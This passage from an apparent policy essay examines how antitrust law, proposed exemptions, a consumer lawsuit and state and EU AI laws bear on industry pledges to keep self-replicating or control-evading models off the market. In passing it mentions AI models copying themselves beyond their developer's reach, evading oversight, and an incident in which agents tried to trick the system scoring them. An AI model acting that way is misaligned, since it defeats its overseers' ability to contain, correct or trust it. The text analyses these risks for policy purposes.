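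The plaintiff could also propose a less restrictive alternative, such as a clear warning on the product or sales only to vetted customers. The companies would answer that a warning protects the buyer, but an escaped model could harm people who never bought anything. The judge would then have to decide whether that harm counts. After the engineers' case it may not, so the companies would do well to begin with the benefit to their own customers, such as a bank that wants to be sure its agent will not copy itself somewhere the bank cannot reach.

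## Antitrust exemptions, guidance and the 2026 lawsuit

Miller points out that American law already gives some protection to several kinds of cooperation between competitors. Companies considering a capability norm can study autonomous replication together, help write a test for it and lobby for a law against it. But none of the protections clearly covers the norm itself, a promise to keep a model off the market.

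### What existing law protects

Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 to encourage competitors to do research together. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), anyone who successfully sues them can collect only actual losses instead of triple that amount.

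Felstead points out that the Act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. A joint study of how models replicate could therefore qualify, but a promise not to release such models could not, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending the Act to permit temporary output limits, subject to review, that are linked to a specific safety trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. That would suit a capability norm under which developers withhold a model only until they have fixed the problem.

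In 2004 Congress extended the Act to organisations that develop voluntary standards through open and balanced procedures. Such an organisation could write a replication test and certify models against it with less risk from lawsuits. The protection does not extend to the companies that take part in its work, so it would not cover developers who helped write the test and then agreed to sell only models that passed.

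A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department before carrying it out and ask whether the department would sue. The department's answer is called a business review letter, and the FTC gives similar advisory opinions. The department can change its mind later, and its letter does not bind states or private plaintiffs.

In 2020 the department wrote such a letter about Avanci, a platform that licenses patents for 5G phone technology. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations*, the department concluded that the platform was "unlikely to harm competition", partly because patent owners could still license separately. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be freedom to sell a model that had failed the replication test, which would defeat the norm. Developers could instead offer a weaker safeguard for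 competition, such as letting each company choose its own auditor from several qualified ones.

Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, companies can jointly lobby the government without breaking antitrust law, even if they hope the result will hurt their competitors. Frontier developers could therefore draft a ban on self-replicating models and take it to Congress as a group. The doctrine would not protect them if the lobbying were a sham, or if they began enforcing the ban among themselves while Congress was still debating it.

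### Evidence that uncertainty deters cooperation

The clearest evidence that antitrust concerns discourage cooperation involves distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. American developers say that Chinese labs copy their models this way on an industrial scale, so they have a strong commercial reason to resist it together. Yet Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The companies were losing their lead, so lack of interest is a poor explanation.

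The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the forum to share information for detecting distillation, though they were unsure how much they could lawfully share. This uncertainty seems to have limited their cooperation but not prevented it.

Other evidence is harder to interpret. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that they may have feared regulators, but each company also had an ordinary reason to hide its unreleased work from a rival. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say off the record that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason for not cooperating more. They may be right, but citing the law also makes a company look better than saying it doesn't want to help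 a competitor.

OpenAI said it had worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks without a waiver, which is also evidence that the law does not prevent all contact. A small company with one lawyer might be more cautious. All of this evidence is about sharing information or testing models. A promise to withhold a capability carries more legal risk, so lawyers would presumably resist it more strongly. However, no one has shown that a developer was ready to make such a promise and decided against it because of antitrust law.

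### The guidelines the agencies withdrew

From 2000 until December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaborations among competitors. They included a safety zone for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated, partly because they did not address technologies such as AI, and offered no replacement. FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak objected that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark". Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, also dissented.

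Losing the safety zone probably matters less to frontier developers than the debate suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together would almost certainly exceed the 20 percent share the zone allowed in any market for frontier models, and the zone never covered per se illegal agreements. A few start-ups agreeing on a common test might have qualified. The larger companies did lose the agencies' explanation of how they would analyse an agreement, which had helped lawyers advise clients.

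The agencies kept a separate 2014 policy statement that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* explains that the statement deals with technical details such as threat signatures and internet addresses, and does not adequately cover newer subjects such as ways of bypassing a model's safeguards. A warning that a particular training method had produced a self-replicating model would be even further from what the statement describes.

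On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The FTC accepted comments until April 24. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, asked for a safe harbour covering both AI safety and AI security. It also quoted Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, who would exclude "naked agreements" on output from any safe harbour. A court might treat a signed pledge not to release certain models as such an agreement, so even guidance that safety advocates welcomed might not protect the pledge.

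Antitrust specialists wanted clearer rules for businesses in general. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt*, published in July 2026, several former enforcers and other experts asked the agencies to restore safe harbours, and one said bright-line rules made it easier to advise clients. In September a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether such collaborations were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have published even a draft of new guidelines.

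### What the Banks–Schiff bill would exempt

On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a bill to address this, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). In the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), the sponsors talk mostly about stopping China from copying American models, but the bill would do much more than that.

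One exemption in the bill lets companies exchange information and assistance about a listed AI security risk. The other lets them agree to reduce such a risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. This second exemption therefore covers agreements to withhold a capability.

The listed risks include AI that could substantially reduce the ability of its developer, owner or a responsible public authority to oversee, contain, disable or terminate it. This covers evasion of oversight almost exactly. The list does not name self-replication, but this description should cover it too, because a developer cannot terminate a copy running on someone else's server.

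The exemption would cover a ban on having the capability, training for it or releasing it, but not a ban on advertising it, which would restrict competition the least. The bill also does not limit companies to one capability, so it could protect an agreement on the pace of development. For example, companies could notify the Justice Department of a general pause in frontier training and say that its purpose was to keep future models under control.

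Suppose three developers agree not to release any model that can copy itself to well-defended machines and survive there. Before starting, they would have to send the head of the department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They could then proceed without waiting for the department's approval or reply.

If a customer sued, the developers would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. Under the bill's definition, no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct could have served any other purpose. Their defense could be seriously weakened if, for example, a sales manager had written an email welcoming the pledge because it would keep a cheap competitor off the market. The attorney general could also seek an injunction if the developers failed to prove their purpose,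 or if the agreement was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall.

The exclusive-purpose test creates an awkward choice for the companies' lawyers. Under the rule of reason, their best argument is the benefit to customers. But that benefit also makes AI agents easier to sell, so under the bill the same argument could help the plaintiff show that the companies had a substantial commercial purpose. The companies could present both defences, but the plaintiff could use each to undermine the other.

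### Arguments over the bill

In a Just Security article supporting the bill, Schnabel and Crane argue that the existing protections are too slow and formal. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in one model may need to warn other companies the same day. The research act usually requires a contract, and a review letter or advisory opinion often takes months. New guidelines would not stop private or state lawsuits either. The bill's definition of antitrust law, borrowed from a 2015 cybersecurity statute, includes both state and federal law.

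Schnabel and Crane also give examples in which companies would want to coordinate on more than sharing information. A recent executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models. If several companies wanted to give the government longer, each might hesitate to delay its own release while its rivals went ahead. Since the July breakout, companies might also want the government to examine models earlier in development. Schnabel and Crane argue that antitrust fears would probably stop companies from agreeing to either change. Earlier examination would help enforce a capability norm, because dangerous abilities can appear well before a planned launch.

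Schnabel and Crane cite cybersecurity as a precedent. In April 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not be a barrier to sharing threat information, but companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. Schnabel and Crane think the exemption succeeded mainly because it made the rules clearer, even if it did not much change what was legal.

The 2015 law is a precedent for only half of the Banks–Schiff bill. It let companies exchange information and help one another against hackers, but it did not let them agree to hold back their products. A capability norm would need an exemption for such agreements, which has weaker precedent. That exemption would change what competitors may do, whereas the 2015 law mostly clarified what they could already do.

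The safeguards are also uneven. The bill expressly rules out price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts under the information-sharing exemption, but this clause does not mention agreements to delay or limit AI. The exclusive-purpose test would probably exclude price-fixing from those agreements too, but a court would have to infer this. The bill withholds the companies' notices from the public, so a start-up might not learn that its larger rivals had reached an agreement affecting its market. The exemption has no expiry date, and the bill does not require companies to let smaller developers join or to use an independent test. Congress could fix each of these problems while keeping the exemption.

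Schnabel and Crane disclose that their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, gave the sponsors' offices input on the bill. Google, the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm and several technology groups endorsed the bill. This range of support makes it harder to dismiss as one company's project, but Google would be among the exemption's main users.

Opponents such as Hanley and Rao distrust the companies' motives. Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that seek both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, since a company could want antitrust protection until regulation arrives. But broader requests invite more suspicion. AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump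 Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An exemption limited to self-replication would give the companies less to exploit.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defence bill at one stage of the 2026 negotiations. As a separate bill, the exemption had one Republican co-sponsor in the Senate, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). Even if the exemption passes, it will not bind the European Commission, which could still investigate an agreement that affected customers in Europe.

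### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed the first lawsuit over the 2026 slowdown talks. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

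The complaint, as quoted by Stan, says the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It treats Amodei's essay of September 12 as a contract offer, and the favourable responses from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis the same day as acceptance. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, disclosed the company's existing work with Anthropic and Google.

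The plaintiffs also argue that the executives showed they knew they were coordinating when they asked for a waiver, and showed intent when they went ahead without one. The plaintiffs can oppose the alleged pact without arguing that AI is safe. Their complaint does not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI could "spin out of human control" if private agreements govern its safety. Fortune reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies lobbying for regulation or for an exemption.

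The plaintiffs' best evidence is Lehane's disclosure. Weeks of talks between competitors give a court a reason to ask what they discussed, whereas an executive who likes a rival's essay has not agreed to anything. The alleged agreement also resembles a limit on output, so the companies would struggle to defend it if the plaintiffs could prove it.

But the evidence of an agreement is thin. The complaint has no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. According to press accounts, the public statements did not set a speed limit, a starting date or a penalty. Lehane said the companies were working on safety, which could mean shared tests rather than slower releases. The request for a waiver also supports the defence, because a company that still wants permission to discuss a subject may not have reached an agreement on it. The judge could dismiss the case at the outset under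 the *Twombly* rule on pleading an agreement.

The harm is also hard to measure. If the agreement began on September 12, a subscriber paying $20 a month had spent about $4 by the time of the lawsuit. If slower progress had reduced the subscription's value by 5 percent, each subscriber would have lost about 20 cents, or $2 million in total for ten million subscribers before trebling. The loss would grow with time, but the plaintiffs would still need to show what the companies would have released without the agreement. An injunction would be easier to justify on this point because plaintiffs can seek one against a threatened loss.

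The case would not directly affect a norm against dangerous capabilities, because subscribers would struggle to show that they lose anything when a model cannot escape. A ruling on the evidence could still affect how companies adopt such a norm. If the court accepted the plaintiffs' theory of offer and acceptance, developers would have to avoid even welcoming one another's rules in public. If it also accepted the argument about the waiver, companies might be afraid to ask publicly what the law allows.

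As of early December 2026, the press does not appear to have covered any later filing in the case. The usual next step would be a motion to dismiss, which the court could decide long before any trial.

### The Chamber of Commerce panel

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. The Chamber published the answers anonymously and did not say how many experts took each view.

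One expert thought that rule-of-reason analysis could handle legitimate cooperation but asked for "prompt (!)" replies to requests for review letters or advisory opinions. Another thought a review letter suited the problem well and had little faith that Congress would write a coherent exemption. That expert also wished for more confidence in the current agencies. A third thought that a standards organisation might be able to address safety concerns under existing law. At least one was willing to accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

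An expert who preferred guidance to a statute argued that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily when technology changes. They can, but they also withdrew their guidelines suddenly in 2024, which showed why companies might not want to rely on guidance alone. If most of these experts saw no need for an exemption even for something close to a pace agreement, they would probably see less need for one to protect a narrow norm.

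### What would settle the question

A court ruling that the rule of reason applies to a narrow safety pledge would help most, because it would guide private plaintiffs and state enforcers as well as federal ones. Only an appeals court's ruling would bind other judges in the region. But companies would first have to sign a pledge and be sued over it, and *Buist* may end without a ruling on this question.

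| Step | Effect on federal enforcement | Effect on private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Review letter on one capability norm | Justice Department unlikely to sue if the facts stay the same | Plaintiffs can still sue |
| New joint guidelines | Lower risk for companies that follow them | Plaintiffs can still sue, but a judge may find the guidelines persuasive |
| Dismissal of *Buist* for lack of an agreement | Little | Public statements alone become weaker evidence |
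| Appeals court applies the rule of reason to a safety pledge | Companies can defend the pledge's benefits | Companies can defend the pledge's benefits |
| Banks–Schiff bill becomes law | Injunctions remain possible | Companies gain a defence that they must prove |

A business review letter would be the quickest useful step for a capability norm. Developers could submit a complete plan with a published replication test, a choice of independent auditors and a separate contract for each company, and promise not to exchange prices or release dates. A favourable letter would give other companies a design to copy, and its reasoning could help persuade a judge in a private case. The agencies can act fast when they choose to. In 2020 they committed to answering urgent requests about pandemic health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

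Companies would find it much harder to get a letter for a pace agreement, since the department would have to approve a delay in products that customers want. They probably need Congress to act if they want such an agreement. For a norm against self-replication, they could start by sending the department a plan, which would also give enforcers the details that the official said in September they needed.

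## How industry norms become law, or delay it

A statute could require frontier developers to leave out a capability, whereas an antitrust exemption would only let them agree to do so. Companies' voluntary practices have already shaped laws in California, New York and the European Union. In September 2026, however, the White House chose industry self-policing over new regulation (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

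### Four ways a law can relate to a norm

Lawmakers can turn a norm into law by requiring every company to follow an existing industry practice. If all frontier developers tested for autonomous replication before each release, a legislature could require the same test by statute.

They can also make each company's own promise binding without deciding what the promise must contain. A company that had published a strict threshold for replication would have to keep to it, while a rival with a looser threshold would only have to keep to its own.

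Companies or officials may instead argue that a law is unnecessary or premature while the industry follows the norm. They may be sincere, and they may be right if companies keep following it.

Finally, a law can override the norm with a different rule. The new rule might be stricter, for example if a government agency chose the tests that companies used to choose. It might also be looser, for example if Congress cancelled state AI laws and put little in their place. Companies would then be keeping their promises voluntarily again.

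### What a legal mandate changes

A fine can deter even a company that expects the race to end soon and so cares little how rivals respond later, because it offsets the profit from the breach. If breaking the norm brings an extra profit of G and the regulator catches a breach with probability q, a fine F removes the expected gain when q × F is at least G. With G = 4, a regulator that catches a quarter of breaches needs a fine of at least 16.

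A law also binds developers that never joined the norm, and it means nobody has to punish a breach by relaxing their own safeguards. Anthropic made a similar argument when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, warning that without a law developers might cut back their safety disclosures to compete. The same reasoning applies to a pace agreement, but G is much larger for a pace agreement, so the fines would also have to be much larger.

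Once a norm becomes law, most of the antitrust problem disappears, because a company that obeys a statute has not made an agreement with its rivals. Two risks remain. Companies could still agree never to do better than the law requires, as the German car makers did with diesel exhaust. A state could also let the companies write the rules. North Carolina let a board made up mostly of practising dentists regulate dentistry, and the board told people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court refused the board immunity from antitrust law because the state did not actively supervise it. A state law requiring developers to follow whatever replication standard they agreed on could fail to give them immunity for the same reason.

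### California's SB 53

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called SB 53 the legislature's "weaker sequel".

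Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It mainly makes companies' own promises binding. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A model is a frontier model if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

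The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not mention self-replication. A model that copied itself to a stranger's server would presumably have evaded control, but a developer could argue that a few copies were unlikely to do harm on that scale.

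The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, its use of outside evaluators, and how it manages risks from models used inside the company, including "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A ban on release would not cover these internal risks. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of them every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

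SB 53 does not ban any capability. Each developer sets its own thresholds and decides what happens when a model crosses them. It can change these rules if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, when the law was already in force, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, which the law did not require it to keep. Strong promises also carry more legal risk, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework and violations of a vague framework are harder to catch. The law could therefore discourage companies from restoring the numerical replication thresholds they have dropped.

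Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. It is unclear whether OpenAI's July breakout qualifies. The agents tried to trick the system that scored them, but the damage was small, and how much the catastrophic risk increased could be disputed.

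Rivals would learn little from the reports because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, beginning on January 1, 2027. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under the law.

The legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already "voluntarily established" the use and publication of such frameworks "as an industry best practice", but found that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. In September 2026 Newsom added two laws on outside checks of these companies. According to Lau and colleagues, SB 813 sets up a way to certify independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors.

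### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 forbade a large developer to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required tests of whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user". The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

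Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped the ban on deployment and followed California's approach of requiring developers to publish a framework and comply with it. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The amendments also cut the fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

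New York dropped a proposed ban on deploying dangerous models in favour of a practice that the leading companies already followed and California had already made compulsory. The ban would have been closer to a capability norm than anything California had enacted.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act is more clearly linked to a voluntary norm on replication itself. In their 2023 White House commitments, the companies named self-replication as a subject for testing, and that October the G7 countries put nearly the same words into a voluntary code for AI developers. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, less than a year after the companies made their commitments, uses similar wording in Recital 110, which lists among possible systemic risks those "from models of making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'". The recital also mentions unintended problems of control and says that international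 approaches had identified these dangers.

The act's binding duties are in Article 55, since a recital only explains the law. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act presumes that a model may carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2, 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's separate rules for high-risk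 uses such as hiring.

The Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how companies can comply. It makes loss of control one of four risks that signatories must always assess, and lists self-replication, deception and resistance to having goals changed among its possible causes. Signatories must write a safety framework much like the ones frontier developers already had. They may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

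This resembles the most demanding promise the companies made in Seoul in 2024, but a regulator oversees it. Companies still propose their own criteria for what is acceptable, but they must justify them to the Commission. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show by other means that it does.

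| Law | In force | Words on replication or control | What companies must do | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Publish and follow their own framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | January 1, 2027 | Closely follows California | Publish and follow their own framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
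| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | "Self-replicating" in a recital, loss of control in the code | Test for and reduce systemic risk; code signatories hold back models with unacceptable risk | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European rules go furthest because they require companies to reduce the risk as well as describe how they manage it. None of the three bans autonomous replication outright, and none is an agreement on the pace of development.

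### Congress and the states

Federal lawmakers could replace the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law replaces it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. It also lets California accept an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of its own, but only for incident reporting.

The first attempts to override state AI laws offered little in return. The Senate rejected one by 99 votes to 1 in 2025, according to Sen. Warner's office. Mollenkamp reports in *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* that in December of that year President Trump ordered federal agencies to sue states whose AI laws were "onerous" and to limit their access to some federal funds. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though it can make the law expensive to defend.

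In 2026 proposals to preempt state AI laws began to offer federal safety rules in exchange. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft came days after Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported. In July Obernolte introduced a House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

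Senate negotiators had their own draft by September. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). This could be a good trade for a capability norm. California can fine a developer for breaking the developer's own framework, whereas a federal agency with blocking power could keep a self-replicating model off the market even if that framework allowed it. The trade would be bad if the final bill kept the override but dropped the blocking power.

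Other senators wanted mandatory testing. Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful systems for dangerous behaviour, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market. Companies that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

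The July bill, in the text from Sen. Warner's office (2026), covers any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone "could modify" to do substantially the same. This is broad enough to include a model whose safeguards prevent it from replicating, since a thief might remove those safeguards. But giving the weights to another organisation creates one more place where someone could steal them.

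Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence altogether. His proposal is part of the wider debate about the pace and direction of AI development. A company could obey a ban on self-replicating models and still pursue superintelligence.

### September 29, 2026

In September, senators tried to pass two AI safety bills by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. One of them, Republican John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, was blocked in the middle of the month, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

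On September 29, Warner tried the same procedure with a newer bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, as Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). Warner promised to keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the November elections.

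Trump and the heads of the AI companies signed the White House accord the same day. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who stood with them, promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). These events look like a clear case of a voluntary agreement displacing a law.

The timing weakens the case. Kennedy's bill had failed almost two weeks before the companies signed anything. Cruz's talks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bipartisan safety bill had also stalled by early morning on September 29, hours before the ceremony. Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the election and that he was "frustrated by that", as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). A single objection can block a request for unanimous consent, so a failed request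 is also weak evidence of what most senators would support.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that White House officials were considering whether to turn the accord into laws or regulations. Many campaigners want the companies' version replaced sooner. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other organisations asked for mandatory government standards with independent audits, and for states to keep the right to go further. They welcomed the companies' recent offers of transparency but objected that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

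### A standards authority without a statute

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a more permanent voluntary body that would test the most powerful systems before release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from Demis Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for an industry-funded body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind that month. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the regulator's effectiveness would depend on design choices officials were already making.

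The three companies initially wanted federal oversight too. Their plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, so they decided to go ahead without the government (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). As of late September, the founders hoped to open the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

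The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. It would also turn companies' voluntary safety promises into specific practices, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). This could be its most useful function for a capability norm, because it could require a single replication test with a single pass mark.

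The authority's founders had not decided whether it would run such tests itself or leave them to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models now. 金融界 reported that they had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. The reports did not describe any enforcement powers. It is also unclear how the authority would fit with the regular meetings on standards that six companies promised in the White House accord, since Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the authority's founders. An auditor might also need approval from both the authority and California.

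### What FINRA has that the authority would lack

Before FINRA existed, American investment bankers tried to regulate themselves without a law. In the early 1930s they had written a code of fair practice under a New Deal statute, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1935. They tried to continue voluntarily but could not discipline firms that ignored the code. Congress solved this in 1938 with the Maloney Act, which let brokers form associations supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The next year they founded the National Association of Securities Dealers, which became FINRA in 2007 after merging with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

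The Maloney Act also let the association's members refuse non-members the trade discounts they gave each other, so a firm that avoided the rules paid the same prices as the public. Without a statute, such an agreement would have looked like an illegal boycott. In 1983 Congress required nearly all brokers who dealt with the public to join such an association.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned |
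|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Founded by three companies, with no legal duty to join |
| Who approves its rules | The SEC | No public body |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
| Review of its decisions | The SEC, then the courts | No public regulator; ordinary lawsuits |

Federal supervision also gives financial self-regulators much of their protection from antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas dealer without giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against the exchange, in part because the SEC had no power to review the order. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court allowed fixed commissions, normally among the clearest antitrust violations, because the SEC supervised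 them. A start-up that failed the authority's replication test could bring a case like Silver's, and the authority could not cite similar federal supervision in its defense.

The brokers' association protected its members despite federal supervision. In 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq market, who had kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide. Aidan Gomez of Cohere has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Nasdaq case shows why a smaller developer might worry about a body founded by its largest competitors, even if a federal regulator supervised it.

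FINRA's history supports the view that voluntary bodies help bring about laws, since the bankers' failed attempt at self-regulation led to a statute within three years. But the bankers wanted the law, and Congress had already created the SEC and was reforming finance after a crash. Congress has no comparable AI regulator to build on.

### Gene synthesis

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order, and an unscreened order could help a customer build a dangerous virus. Screening orders resembles a norm against dangerous AI capabilities more than an agreement on the pace of AI development, because companies refuse a few dangerous sales and still compete for all the others.

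In November 2009, five competitors with about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. They agreed to compare every order with a database of dangerous organisms, check who their customers were and have experts review suspicious matches. Two companies had proposed a cheaper, fully automated method earlier that year, which critics said would miss too much, but the consortium kept human reviewers.

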